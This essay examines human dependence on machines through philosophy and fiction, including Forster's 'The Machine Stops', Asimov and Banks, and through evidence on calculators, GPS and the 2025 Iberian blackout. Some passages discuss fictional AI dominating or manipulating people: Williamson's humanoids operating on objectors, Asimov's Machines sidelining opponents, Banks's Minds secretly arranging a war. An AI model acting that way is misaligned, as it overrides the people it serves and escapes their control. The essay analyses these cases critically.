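Perhaps engineers could build a machine incapable of wanting to harm people. Sparrow distinguishes this from a machine that merely never will want to. The second kind could still do harm if it changed its mind, so he counts it as a master. The first kind would leave people free, but he doubts that anyone could build it and wonders whether something with such fixed desires would be an agent. Luck has a good answer to the last point, which is that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less than agents.

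A stronger objection from Sparrow is that a machine with locked motives also has a locked idea of what is good for people, as Williamson's humanoids do. To avoid domination, the machine would have to be locked into following people's own judgement of their interests, even when they change their minds. This would be much harder to build in than kindness, partly because the designers would have to settle whose judgement counts when people disagree.

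### Several machines, or a way out

If one machine is too powerful to contest, several might restrain one another. Asimov's world has four, but they all follow the same law and reach compatible conclusions, so they don't act as a check on one another. Banks's Minds differ more. In his novel *Excession* (1996), some of them secretly arrange a war and others uncover the plot. One ship reads people's minds without permission. The other Minds find this disgusting, so they shun the ship and give it an obscene nickname.

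Rivalry among the Minds reduces the power that any one of them has over people, because each has to worry about the others. But ordinary humans do almost none of the checking in *Excession*. They may be quite safe while the Minds disagree, and would have little influence if the Minds came to terms. Rival machines would help more if people could appeal to one against another and be sure that the ruling would be enforced, as a citizen can take a government to court, though the judges would still be machines that no voter could replace.

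The right to leave looks more promising, because it doesn't require people to defeat anyone. In Banks's account, ships and habitats can break away more easily than a province on a planet, since they can move and are nearly self-sufficient. Individuals can leave too. In his novella *The State of the Art*, a Culture citizen named Linter decides to stay on Earth in 1977, and his ship lets him. People who can leave have less reason to flatter the machines that govern them, and machines that want human company have some reason to treat people well.

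However, Linter can leave only because the ship agrees, and Sparrow would say that permission to go is one more favour from a master. The right to leave would be secure only if the machine could not refuse, or at least could not refuse without some penalty to itself. People would also need somewhere to go that the same machines don't control, and the ability to live there. Mason could have left Campbell's Machine at any time because he knew how to feed himself. Most of his neighbours could not have survived a winter, so the freedom to leave would have been of little use to them.

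## A machine that nobody understands any more: Forster's "The Machine Stops"

Unlike Campbell's Machine, which left on purpose and told people why, the Machine in Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) breaks down gradually. The people who live inside it keep finding reasons not to worry, and by the time they want to leave, they have given up the equipment they would need.

Forster, better known for novels such as *Howards End*, published the story in the *Oxford and Cambridge Review* in November 1909. *Man is the Measure* (Jonsson, 2012) notes that Forster said he was answering the optimistic futures of H. G. Wells. He called the story a reaction to one of Wells's "earlier heavens" but didn't say which. *Radium Age 100 (39)* (Glenn, 2015) picks *When the Sleeper Wakes* (1899), in which Londoners live in a many-layered underground society. Others pick *A Modern Utopia* (1905), which seems more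 likely because many of the Londoners in the earlier book are miserable.

Critics in the 1960s thought little of the story, and one quoted in Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books* called it the "most tedious" of Forster's short stories. Its reputation rose as computer networks spread. According to March-Russel, in *When the Machine Stops*, readers in the 1990s saw it as a forecast of virtual reality and the World Wide Web, and after the Covid-19 pandemic they saw it as a story about lockdown. Those readings concern screens and loneliness, but Forster treats maintenance just as carefully, and the people in the story die because the Machine is badly maintained.

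### Life in the rooms

Nearly everyone in the story lives alone in a small hexagonal room underground, and the rooms are the same all over the world. Vashti, who lectures on the history of music, has buttons for food, clothes, hot baths and literature, and switches that connect her to several thousand acquaintances. When she says she is unwell, her son telegraphs her doctor, and an apparatus drops from the ceiling to treat her. Her only book, the Book of the Machine, lists which button to press in any situation.

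People have lost physical strength as well as skills. When a passenger boarding an air-ship drops his Book, he doesn't pick it up, because he is used to the floor of his room raising it for him. Instead, he feels the muscles of his arm to see how they have failed him. The authorities also keep people weak by examining infants at birth and killing any who seem likely to grow up strong, reasoning that an athlete could never be happy in a room.

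Vashti's son Kuno is stronger than most. He trains by walking up and down the railway platform and exercising until he can hold out his pillow for many minutes. Then he climbs an old ventilation shaft and comes out in Wessex, in the south of England, where he survives by breathing air that escapes from the shaft. Long white "worms" from the Machine's Mending Apparatus drag him back. He tells his mother that he saw a living woman on the surface, and she decides he is mad. The Committee has threatened him with Homelessness, which means putting him out on the surface to die.

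### The way out closes

In the years after Kuno's escape, the authorities abolish respirators, which people need to breathe on the surface. Few people visit the surface, and thinkers like Vashti have long considered such visits vulgar and unproductive. Nobody seems to intend the change as imprisonment. Some lecturers complain that they can no longer see their subjects, but they soon find that a lecture on the sea is just as stimulating when they compile it from other lectures.

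Giving up respirators seems harmless because people don't use them, but they become valuable when the air fails. In the final panic, people in the tunnels scream for them. A respirator alone would not have been a fallback, since most of these people couldn't have climbed a ladder or found food, but nobody could have begun to build a fallback without one.

Abolishing respirators also stops people from checking the universal belief that the surface can't support human life. Their evidence is that they have seen the bones of people whom the authorities expelled after a rebellion, and that nobody on an air-ship has reported any survivors, although the passengers keep the blinds down. A few people with respirators could have tested Kuno's claim in a week or so. A famous lecturer now receives tremendous applause for warning against "first-hand ideas".

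At about the same time, people begin to worship the Machine openly, and anyone who refuses a minimum of belief risks Homelessness. This is bad for maintenance, because reporting a serious fault becomes a kind of blasphemy. When Kuno tells his mother that the Machine is stopping, she tells a friend that the idea would be impious if it weren't mad.

### Everyone knows a part

People still operate the Machine, but nobody understands "the monster as a whole". Its designers are dead, and although they left full directions, each of their successors has mastered only a portion of them. As operators get better at their own duties, they understand less of their neighbours'.

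Society in Forster's story has lost the knowledge of how the jobs fit together, which the designers had and the operators never did. This differs from deskilling, because each operator may be better at the job than the person who had it before, and more practice at it would not supply the missing knowledge. People once understood Forster's Machine, whereas Asimov's Machines had become too difficult for anyone to follow. Presumably somebody could understand Forster's again by studying all the directions, but nobody has a reason to while everything works.

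Dividing knowledge among people is efficient most of the time, but it causes trouble when a fault in one person's area causes a fault in another's. Suppose that bath water stinks because a pump is slow, and the pump is slow because a distant power station is failing. The people in charge of the baths and the people in charge of the pumps may each find nothing wrong with their own equipment.

The authorities eventually try to spread the knowledge more widely by asking the people of Sumatra to learn how the central power station in France works.

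### Faults that people get used to

Vashti first notices a gasping sigh in her music. A friend hears a jarring noise and can't tell whether it is in the wall or in the friend's own head. The artificial fruit goes mouldy, the bath water begins to stink and the poetry machine produces bad rhymes. People complain bitterly about these faults at first. They eventually stop, although nobody has repaired anything, and Vashti comes to hear the sigh as part of the melody.

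Ordinary people can judge the Machine's condition only by their complaints, and they soon get used to each new defect. They compare the bath water with last month's, which is always only slightly better, so they miss the steady decline they would see if they compared it with the water of ten years ago. Williamson's humanoids had to operate on unhappy people to stop them objecting, but Vashti and her friends adjust on their own.

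Getting used to small annoyances, such as bad rhymes, is usually sensible, but people can put up with a fault and still record it. A simple dated log of faults would have shown that everything was getting worse at once, even after people had stopped minding.

The decay has already gone a long way when, one day, beds fail to appear all over the world. The narrator dates the collapse of humanity from this "ludicrous matter". A missing bed may not be a worse mechanical fault than foul water, but people can't learn to do without sleep, so this time the complaints don't die away.

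### Complaints that travel in a circle

When Vashti complains about her music, the authorities refer her to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to fix it shortly. She threatens to go to the Central Committee, but the Mending committee replies that the Central Committee accepts no personal complaints and that she must go through the Mending committee. She does, and it promises to forward her complaint in its turn. When she asks whether anyone else has complained, it refuses to answer.

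The committee Vashti is complaining about controls the only route to the Central Committee, which may therefore never learn how bad things are. Its refusal to say whether others have complained also makes a worldwide failure look to each person like private bad luck. Vashti tells a friend that there never was such an unfortunate woman as herself. Publishing the number of complaints would have corrected this impression with almost no effort.

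After the beds fail, people suspect sabotage and call for somebody's death. The Committee of the Mending Apparatus calms them by admitting that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. This is worse news than the failed beds, because the Apparatus is what repairs everything else, yet people complain less. A famous lecturer tells his audience that the Apparatus has treated them so well in the past that they should wait patiently for it to recover, as if it were ill.

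### A repair system that needs repair

The Mending Apparatus used to work very well. By the end of the day, it had sealed the hole that Kuno made. While it works, faults elsewhere hardly matter, which may be why nobody has thought about what would happen if it failed.

The failure is so dangerous because it speeds up. Suppose that ten things break every week and the Apparatus can mend twelve, so nothing stays broken for long. If it wears out a little and can mend only nine, the backlog grows by one each week. Eventually the backlog will include parts of the Apparatus or of its power supply. It can then mend only eight things a week, and later seven, so the backlog grows faster and faster. Forster gives no figures, but his story follows this course, with a long period of small annoyances and then a quick end.

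A repair system with its own power and spare parts could have stopped this spiral, as could people with the tools and knowledge to fix the Mending Apparatus. There are rumours that it is almost mended, but the story never shows anyone repairing it.

The light fades and the air turns foul. Both improve for a while but never fully recover. Then the whole communication system stops without warning while Vashti is giving a lecture, and she is rather displeased when nobody applauds. The complaints, the committees' promises and the lecturer's encouragement had all travelled through this system, so people could not organise a response even if they knew what to do. The hum they have heard since birth stops too, and the silence alone kills thousands.

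Vashti's door still opens, because its simple hinge doesn't depend on the power station, and she thinks the Machine has been mended. Then she sees the crowd fighting in the tunnel, shuts the door and goes back to pressing buttons. When she opens it again by accident, most of the crowd are dying or dead. She finds Kuno among them, and he tells her that people are living on the surface, hidden in the mist and the ferns. An air-ship crashes into the city and kills them both.

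### Does the Machine want anything?

Kuno believes that the Machine has judgement of its own. He says that people made it to do their will and can no longer make it obey. He also says that it develops, but not on human lines, and that it would let people die if it could work without them. If he is right, the Machine belongs in the same group as the humanoids and Banks's Minds.

Some of what happens supports Kuno. The worms seize him as he runs about the grass, and one kills the woman who came to help him. When he asks to become a father, he is refused, and the narrator explains that his was not a type that the Machine "desired to hand on". But the narrator has just said that the Committee refused him, and people in the story seem to credit the Machine with decisions that committees make. The worms had come to mend a leak, and they dragged down brushwood and bundles of fern along with Kuno,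 which looks more like a fixed routine than a manhunt.

The narrator explains the changes differently. The Central Committee announces them but doesn't cause them, because it is yielding to a pressure whose source nobody knows. Each year people serve the Machine "with increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". On this account, nothing in the system needs to have an aim. Many people each keep their own part running, and together they keep the Machine running whether or not it still does them any good.

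The ending supports the narrator. A machine with any judgement that wanted to survive would surely have set people to work on the Mending Apparatus while there was time. Asimov's Machines protect themselves by easing their opponents out of important jobs. Forster's Machine has millions of worshippers who would do anything for it, but it gives them no instructions. Kuno is probably right that it would let people die, but that doesn't require intent, since a boiler would also let its owners freeze. Jonsson reads his remark as describing indifference in a society that has become more concerned with keeping the Machine going than with keeping people safe.

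If the Machine has no will, it can't dominate anyone in Pettit's sense. The Committee can, because it can send people out to die and no one can challenge it. It has this power over people even though, unusually for a tyrant, it can't get a bed mended.

### Was the mistake to depend on tools at all?

The narrator concludes from the collapse that technology was a heavenly garment as long as people could take it off at will, but that it has now strangled them. Jonsson objects that people could never take it off. They have depended on tools for survival at least since they learned to control fire, and even Robinson Crusoe fetched tools from his wrecked ship. In her view, the people in the story go wrong by adapting to one narrow environment and shutting out everything beyond it, which leaves them unable to adapt to anything else. She compares the Machine to a sinking ship with its passengers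 locked below deck.

This is more useful than the narrator's moral, because it separates dependence, which nobody can avoid altogether, from having no alternative. But Jonsson emphasizes changes in the wider environment, and the failure in the story seems to come from inside. An equally sealed machine with better maintenance might have lasted many more centuries. The whole world also relies on one power station. If each continent had run its own machine, people in Brazil might have survived the failure in France and learned from it.

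Jonsson also points out that the people's bodies have declined less than it seems. Kuno fairly quickly becomes fit enough to reach the surface, and some of the Homeless survive there. Perhaps many others could have followed him, but they would have needed air and food while they trained.

### Why the passengers in *WALL-E* recover

The people in Pixar's film *WALL-E* (2008) are in much the same condition as Vashti, but they recover. Seven hundred years after their ancestors left an Earth made uninhabitable by rubbish, they live on a starliner, floating in chairs and watching screens. The ship's autopilot has a secret order never to take them home, because the head of the company that built the ship had decided that nobody could clean up the planet. When a robot brings back a living plant, the captain struggles to his feet, switches off the autopilot and takes the ship home. The closing credits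 show people and robots farming and building together.

Several things have to go right for this to happen. The autopilot has a working off switch that a person can reach. The ship's computer has kept its records of Earth, and the captain can question it in plain speech. The passengers can stand up when they need to, after generations in chairs. They also accept the idea of a harder life very readily, which Russell doubts people would do.

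Above all, the ship never breaks down, so after the passengers leave, it can still feed them and its robots can help them while they learn to farm. Vashti's neighbours would have had to learn everything at once, in the dark, with the air running out. Recovering a lost skill takes time, however complete the recovery. If Kuno had persuaded people to try the surface while the Machine still worked, they might have had as good a chance as the passengers.

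### A child who knows only a machine

Ted Chiang's story "Dacey's Patent Automatic Nanny" (2011) is about somebody who never had the ability. SuperSummary's *Exhalation*, a study guide to the Chiang collection that reprints the story, gives the plot in detail. Reginald Dacey, a Victorian mathematician, discovers that a nanny has been cruel to his son Lionel and decides that a machine would do better. His Automatic Nanny runs on springs and has no judgement. He and a manufacturer sell 150 of them in six months, but in 1901 one throws a child to his death after the parents tamper with its springs, and the public loses interest. Years later Lionel sets out to prove his father right by having one of the machines raise a boy called Edmund.

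The machine looks after Edmund until he is two. He then fails to respond to Lionel, who leaves him in an institution. At five he is small for his age and isn't growing normally. A doctor there, Thackery Lambshead, suspects that he needs contact with a machine rather than with people, and obtains one of the old nannies from Lionel. Edmund starts to grow. When he is thirteen, the staff begin to teach him using mechanical arms made for handling radioactive material, and they speak through a device that makes their voices sound robotic. He does well, and they realise that they had misjudged his intelligence because they had no way of communicating with him.

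Edmund cannot accept care or teaching directly from a human being, presumably because he spent his first two years with a machine, when other children are learning to do so from people. This kept him from developing many other abilities, since nobody could teach him anything until the staff found a way round it. He never learns to accept care directly from people. Lionel, full of remorse, buys a pair of mechanical arms and an intercom, takes Edmund home and looks after him through them until Edmund dies.

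Vashti and Kuno also grew up in a world that discouraged touch, and the authorities sent Kuno to a public nursery as a baby. Yet his kiss at the end comforts them both. Forster assumes that the capacity for human closeness survives a lifetime of neglect, while Chiang's story suggests that it may never develop if a child has no chance to use it early enough.

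## Forgotten arithmetic and map-reading: Asimov's "The Feeling of Power", calculators and satellite navigation

Chiang's Edmund never makes up for what he missed in his first two years. In Asimov's *The Feeling of Power* (February 1958), a whole civilisation has forgotten how to calculate, but a busy politician learns how in a week.

### A technician who can multiply

In Isaac Asimov's "The Feeling of Power", Earth has been at war with the planet Deneb for years. Myron Aub, an ageing technician who failed every test for talent, multiplies 17 by 23 on paper in front of a general and a congressman. The congressman checks the answer, 391, on his pocket computer. The general suspects a trick, so he picks the next two numbers himself, 5,738 and 7,239. Aub gets the right answer again, though he needs several sheets of paper and the general gets out his watch.

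Aub's hobby is rebuilding ancient computers. Computers now design other computers, so nobody knows how a modern one works. But people designed the early ones, and Aub found he could study their workings and carry out the same steps by hand. His superiors name the method "graphitics". Shuman, the programmer who discovered him, soon learns to divide, and after a week the congressman is confident enough to show the president how to multiply.

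Relearning arithmetic is easy in the story because Aub has already worked out how to do it. He could do so only because some old computers were simple enough to copy and he happened to enjoy rebuilding them, much as Campbell's hobbyists happened to enjoy growing vegetables. If nobody had known how the old computers worked, people would have had to invent arithmetic again, though having a machine that gives the right answer to any sum would have helped them greatly. Aub learned his times tables by trying sums on a computer, and he knows that seven times three is twenty-one because the computer always gives that answer.

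The congressman promises the president that Aub's discovery will bring "liberation from the machine", lower spending on computers and some credit for the party in power. The general wants to put men in missiles because, he says, a ship without a computer would cost a tenth as much and "a man is much more dispensable than a computer". Aub had hoped his method might lead to better transport. He writes in a note that he can't face the responsibility, then kills himself. At the funeral Shuman reflects with deep satisfaction that nine times seven is sixty-three and that he doesn't need a computer to tell him so.

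Putting men in missiles to do the calculations is absurd as military planning, because Shuman takes five minutes to divide 27 by 13 and a missile would probably have landed by then. But the joke depends on the quite plausible idea that recovering a skill doesn't give people any say in how it is used. The men in the missiles will be worse off than they were before they learned to multiply.

Asimov never explains how people forgot arithmetic. Presumably schools stopped teaching it once every child had a computer. Real schools faced that choice about fifteen years after the story was published, when pocket calculators became cheap.

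### What happened to arithmetic in schools

In 1987 the Los Angeles Times article *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators* reported that some parents and teachers feared children would become so dependent on calculators that they would never really learn to add, subtract, multiply and divide, which is a different worry from adults forgetting how. Researchers, mostly in the United States, had been testing the effect on children since the late 1960s by comparing pupils who used calculators in lessons with pupils who didn't.

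Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of separate studies, cover most of this work. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies, and Ellington (2003) combined 54 later ones. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018), a review for an English education charity, compares the two.

The most relevant results come from tests taken without calculators. Hembree and Dessart found that pupils who had used calculators in lessons did slightly better on these tests, by 0.14 standard deviations across 57 studies, enough to move a pupil from the middle of a group of a hundred past about five others. Ellington found practically no difference in computation (−0.02 across 14 studies) but a gain of 0.17 on a broader measure of calculating skill. Unsurprisingly, both meta-analyses found larger gains, of 0.64 and 0.32, when pupils could also use calculators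 in the test. Pupils who used calculators also did a little better at problem-solving and liked mathematics a little more.

The fear was mostly wrong, but Hembree and Dessart found one exception. In American fourth grade, when children are nine or ten, pupils who had used calculators did worse than other pupils when tested without them, by 0.15 standard deviations, though only seven studies contributed to that figure. International test results from 2007 point the same way. Ten-year-olds scored lower in countries that let them use calculators freely than in countries that restricted or banned them, while fourteen-year-olds scored higher in countries with free use than in those with a ban. Countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the idea that children should get some practice at arithmetic before they rely on calculators.

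The evidence on weaker pupils is less consistent. Hembree and Dessart's figure for them was slightly negative, but this could easily have been chance. Ellington's doctoral dissertation, *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000), an earlier version of her 2003 work, found that the paper-and-pencil skills of low-ability pupils improved. Hodgen and colleagues give her meta-analysis more weight than Hembree and Dessart's from 1986, because it is of higher quality and pupils were more used to calculators by then.

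The effects of calculators depended a good deal on how teachers used them. An English project called Calculator-Aware Number gave children calculators throughout primary school and also taught them mental arithmetic, including how to break numbers into convenient pieces. Teachers expected the children to decide for themselves when a calculator was worth using. In a follow-up study, Ruthven (1998) found that these children understood arithmetic better, were more fluent and used calculators less often than children from other schools.

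Hodgen and colleagues quote his explanation that daily "quickfire" questions in the comparison schools had taught children to do mental arithmetic quickly or give up. The project therefore changed the teaching as much as the equipment, and the better teaching may account for most of the benefit. Still, the project shows that a convenient machine needn't displace the skill it makes unnecessary, provided someone deliberately goes on teaching that skill. A separate English study found lower attainment both where pupils hardly ever used calculators and where they used them on most days.

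These studies don't test the world Asimov described, because they compared ways of teaching arithmetic and in his story nobody teaches it. Most of them also tested pupils straight after the lessons, and Ellington found too few delayed tests to conclude anything about how well the skill lasts. None of them covers adults who learned long division at eleven and haven't done any for thirty years, or students who use AI, which can do both the reasoning and the arithmetic in a problem.

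### What learning London does to the brain

Schools kept teaching arithmetic after calculators arrived, but few people take lessons in finding their way. Most drivers learned by getting lost, which satellite navigation, using the Global Positioning System (GPS), now largely prevents.

London's taxi drivers provide the best evidence of what intensive practice at navigation can do. To get a licence, a trainee has to learn about 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross and thousands of places of interest. This is called "the Knowledge" and usually takes three to four years. Early comparisons found that licensed drivers had more grey matter than other people at the back of the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory and navigation. But people who already had more grey matter there might have been more likely to become taxi drivers.

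To find out, Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, scanned 79 trainees before they started and 31 men who weren't training. Three to four years later they scanned 39 trainees who had qualified, 20 who had failed or given up, and all 31 men who hadn't trained. The three groups had looked alike at the start. By the end, grey matter at the back of the hippocampus had increased only in the men who had qualified.

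The brain change therefore accompanied the learning rather than preceding it. This doesn't show that anyone could have qualified. The successful trainees studied for about 35 hours a week and the unsuccessful ones for about 17, and Woollett and Maguire acknowledge that those who qualified may have had a genetic advantage. The learning also seems to have made some other kinds of memory worse. Newly qualified drivers were worse than the comparison group at redrawing a complicated figure from memory after half an hour. In an earlier study, *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory*, experienced drivers remembered fewer pairs of words than other people.

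The taxi drivers often cited as a warning about GPS were not giving up navigation for a machine. Years of exceptional study enlarged part of their brains, but that isn't evidence that ordinary drivers lose anything when they stop reading maps. Retired taxi drivers are more relevant. Their brains and memories showed the opposite pattern, so the changes may reverse once the practice stops. This evidence comes from comparing different people, though, not from following the same drivers into retirement.

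The Knowledge also shows how much the effort of relearning depends on the standard people want to reach. Someone who relies on GPS to cross her own town could probably learn the way in a few days, so for her GPS is a convenient machine. A stranger who wants to cross London as well as a taxi driver would need years, and about half of all trainees never qualify.

### Does GPS weaken the sense of direction?

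People learn less about a route when GPS guides them along it. In one experiment, walkers who had followed GPS were worse at pointing back to the start and at drawing the route than walkers who had first walked it with a guide. This is to be expected, because the GPS users hadn't needed to pay attention. It matters more whether years of using GPS make people worse at finding their way without it.

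People usually cite Dahmani and Bohbot's *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020) on this. They tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, and asked them in detail how many hours they had used GPS in their lives. The drivers then explored mazes on a computer. In one, six pairs of paths led out from a central platform, with landmarks such as mountains and pyramids in the distance, and the drivers had to learn which path in each pair had an object at the end.

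People can learn this either by working out where the right path lies in relation to the landmarks or by memorising a response, such as "go left when I see the pyramids", which is rather like following a satnav. To tell the two methods apart, Dahmani and Bohbot then paired the paths differently, so that a memorised left turn could lead to the wrong one. People who had learned the layout would still choose correctly.

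Heavier lifetime users of GPS did somewhat worse on five of the eleven measures, with correlations between −0.20 and −0.26. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and one of −0.22 means that differences in GPS use account for about 5 per cent of the differences in scores. The other six measures had no reliable relationship with GPS use.

A comparison at a single time can't show which came first, so the follow-up three years later has received most of the attention. It included only 13 people. Dahmani and Bohbot hadn't planned it at the outset, and many of the original drivers had moved away or couldn't be reached. Those who had used GPS for more hours since the first visit tended to decline more steeply on the second of two trials with the rearranged paths. The correlation was −0.68, but with so few people the plausible range ran from −0.91, a very strong relationship, to −0.10, almost none. On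 the first trial, in the same maze, the correlation was 0.05.

A correlation of −0.68, even if exact, would not show how much anyone's memory declined. If thirteen drivers' scores fell by between 1 and 2 per cent, with the heaviest GPS users' scores falling most, the correlation could be close to −1 even though every decline was negligible. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) nevertheless treats the −0.68 as consistent with a decline in ability of about 30 per cent, and uses that 30 per cent, which can't be derived from the correlation, to fit a mathematical model.

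The correlation also doesn't show what caused what. People whose sense of direction was getting worse may have turned to GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot think this unlikely, because heavy users didn't rate their own sense of direction lower than other people rated theirs. But self-ratings were a poor guide to ability in this study. They had no relationship with performance in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly did worse on the rearranged paths. Dahmani and Bohbot warn against strong conclusions, although their title may suggest more certainty.

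Larger studies since then suggest a smaller effect. *GPS Use and Navigation Ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies and pooled 18 of them. People who used GPS more had a poorer mental picture of their surroundings and rated their sense of direction lower, but 69 per cent of the studies had a high risk of bias. According to PsyPost's *Use of GPS might reduce environmental knowledge and sense of direction*, the relationships were very weak, and the researchers thought that poor navigators might be more likely to rely on GPS in the first place.

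Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, tested 822 Americans on a phone game whose scores predict how well people find their way in real streets. Scores were not significantly associated with reliance on GPS. With that many people, a correlation as large as the ones from Montreal would very probably have shown up. A large effect on ordinary users now looks unlikely, but a small or slow one remains possible, because the game isn't the same test as the mazes and this study also compared people at a single point in time.

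GPS also helps people who never navigated well. Older drivers with a poor sense of direction get about more if they use it, according to Scimex's *GPS technology is helping older adults to be more adventurous*. They may depend on GPS quite heavily, but it lets them make journeys they would otherwise have avoided.

### When a lost skill matters

Hardly anyone can work out a square root on paper, and it would be hard to find anyone harmed by this. A society can lose many skills without much harm. The loss becomes serious if people need the skill in an emergency, if other skills depend on it, or if they need it to check the machine.

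In an emergency there is no time to relearn a lost skill. A driver in Montreal whose phone dies can ask the way, but Inuit travellers in northern Canada traditionally find theirs by the wind, the snowdrifts and the sky, which nobody can learn to do in a snowstorm. Dahmani and Bohbot note that relying too heavily on GPS there can be life-threatening if it breaks down. A spare receiver would help with a flat battery, but it would suggest the same direct routes, which are often unsafe in that terrain. Arithmetic is rarely so urgent, and Asimov's congressman could take a week to learn it.

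Some skills matter because people need them to learn others. The Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* advises that pupils who can't quickly recall number facts may struggle with harder mathematics later. If so, there is good reason to worry about the nine-year-olds, and tests given straight after the lessons would miss most of the damage. The equivalent claim about navigation is more speculative. The hippocampus also helps people remember events, so Dahmani and Bohbot suspect that neglecting navigation might harm it, but they didn't scan anyone's brain. The taxi drivers complicate the idea, since their memory for other things was, if anything, slightly worse.

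Checking a machine usually takes less skill than doing its job. Before multiplying 4271.3 by 289.6 on a calculator, a pupil can estimate the answer as 4000 times 300, or 1.2 million. If the display shows about 123,000, she has pressed a wrong key. She needs a sense of the size of numbers and the habit of using it to make this check, but she doesn't need long multiplication.

That habit seems to be rare. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave 120 American undergraduates an on-screen calculator that secretly added 15 per cent to two of its answers. One question was, in effect, how old a woman born in 1942 would be in 1994. The calculator showed 60 instead of 52, and only 20 of the 94 students who used it for that question redid the sum or entered the right answer. On a harder division problem, 8 of 109 did. In a later experiment, a reward for good performance made students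 more accurate overall but no more suspicious of the calculator.

Nearly all these students could presumably have subtracted 1942 from 1994, so this is over-reliance rather than dependence. Students who were better with numbers used the calculator just as much as the others, but were more likely to notice when it was wrong. People who keep up a skill can therefore check a machine's answers, but they won't necessarily do so.

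In Asimov's story, the general and the congressman check Aub's answers with their pocket computers, but never think to use his arithmetic to check the computers. Although Aub learned his tables from the computers, he is the only person alive who might notice if they started to go wrong.

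## Electricity and satellite timing: skilled people who rely on machines without judgement

People can keep all their skills and still depend on a machine that has no judgement. Rich countries train more engineers, doctors and electricians than any earlier society did, but their inhabitants could not stay warm, fed or in touch with one another for long without an electricity grid. The grid carries current, and its protective switches open when a reading passes a set limit, but it makes no choices about anyone's life. If it stops, people still have their skills but cannot use many of them, as when a surgeon's operating light goes out.

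The power grid in mainland Spain and Portugal failed at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls the blackout the most severe on the European system in over twenty years, and the first that began with too much voltage.

### How the grid failed

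A grid has to keep its voltage within limits. Lightly loaded power lines push the voltage up, and power stations can hold it down by absorbing reactive power, energy that flows back and forth in the lines without doing any work. Spanish wind and solar farms absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so a solar farm that halved its output also halved its absorption, just as the lines, now carrying less power, were pushing the voltage up. Many of these plants could have responded to the voltage directly, but according to the Spanish government's June 2025 report, *Informe no confidencial Comité de análisis 28A*, the rules neither required nor allowed them to.

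In the half hour before the blackout, operators in Spain and France saw the power flows begin to swing. They damped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which left the voltage higher but still within limits. At 12:32 the voltage began to climb. Large wind and solar plants reduced their output, and some rooftop solar panels switched themselves off. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, and the grid lost 355 megawatts. Nineteen seconds later it lost another 727 from plants near Badajoz, and within two more seconds a further 928 across several provinces. Each loss reduced the absorption of reactive power and raised the voltage for the plants that remained. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a trade journalist's summary of the panel's 472-page report, puts the total at more than 2,500 megawatts in about 78 seconds.

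Most of the equipment worked as designed. Switches disconnected plants at high voltage to protect them, although some plants had set theirs to trip earlier than the rules allowed. The automatic defences of both countries also activated correctly, but engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of power, when cutting off customers helps. On 28 April the problem was high voltage, and cutting off customers tends to raise voltage further because it reduces the load on the lines.

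The operators could have lowered the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. About 58 per cent of this capacity was in use at 12:32. They had disconnected some of it minutes earlier, when the swings pulled the voltage down, and did not have time to reconnect it by hand. More training would hardly have helped them. The panel recommends controlling the reactors automatically, which gives machines another task. That seems right for a failure lasting 78 seconds, though people worried about dependence usually recommend giving machines less to do.

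The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects the view of some commentators who blamed the blackout on too much renewable energy or too little inertia, the resistance to sudden change that comes from heavy spinning generators. The panel's simulations support the paper's conclusion about inertia, since adding more would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe. The way Spain operated its renewable plants did contribute to the blackout, as did several conventional power stations that absorbed less reactive power than they should have.

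### What stopped with it

The railways stopped almost completely. The *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026), by Spain's markets regulator, the CNMC, counts 1,879 affected services. The signals and brakes halted the trains safely, but 64 trains on the high-speed network then needed help. Sixteen of these were in stations. Evacuating and assisting the other 48 took more than four hours, and the passengers of two trains spent the night on board in open country.

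Refineries shut down. Petrol stations had fuel, but pumps and payment systems run on electricity, so only stations with backup power could sell it. The plants that turn liquefied gas back into gas also stopped, but customers still got all the gas they wanted because the pipes held a reserve and demand fell.

Hospital generators kept operating theatres and intensive care running, with isolated cases of late starts, temporary faults or trouble getting fuel. Backup power at home could be dangerous. A copy of Wikipedia's article *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* reports at least seven deaths in Spain, three of them from carbon monoxide that probably came from a generator in a home. Wikipedia is a weak source for a death toll, but anyone who has never practised using a generator could make the mistake of running one indoors.

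### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need outside electricity to run their pumps and controls when they start. A few, mainly hydroelectric plants, can start without it, which engineers call a black start. Operators use these plants, or a line from a neighbouring country, to build small working areas called islands. They add customers in steps, because generation and demand have to match at every moment, and then join the islands.

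| Time | Restoration on 28 and 29 April 2025 |
|---|---|
| 12:44 | Power arrives from France at Hernani, in the Basque Country |
| 13:04 | Power arrives from Morocco |
| 13:07 | The first customers, at Irún, get 31 megawatts |
| 14:34 | The Moroccan link trips, and the southern island has to start again |
| 14:46 | All Spanish nuclear plants confirm that they have outside power for their auxiliary systems |
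| 15:14 | The first Spanish thermal power station rejoins the grid |
| 18:36 | Portugal receives power from Spain |
| 00:22 | Portugal completes its restoration |
| 04:00 | Every substation on Spain's transmission grid is live |
| 07:00 | 99.95 per cent of Spanish demand is back |
| 14:36 | Spain ends the state of emergency |

About half of Spanish electricity demand was being met again by late evening. The Spanish government gives the time as 22:30 in one passage and about an hour later in another.

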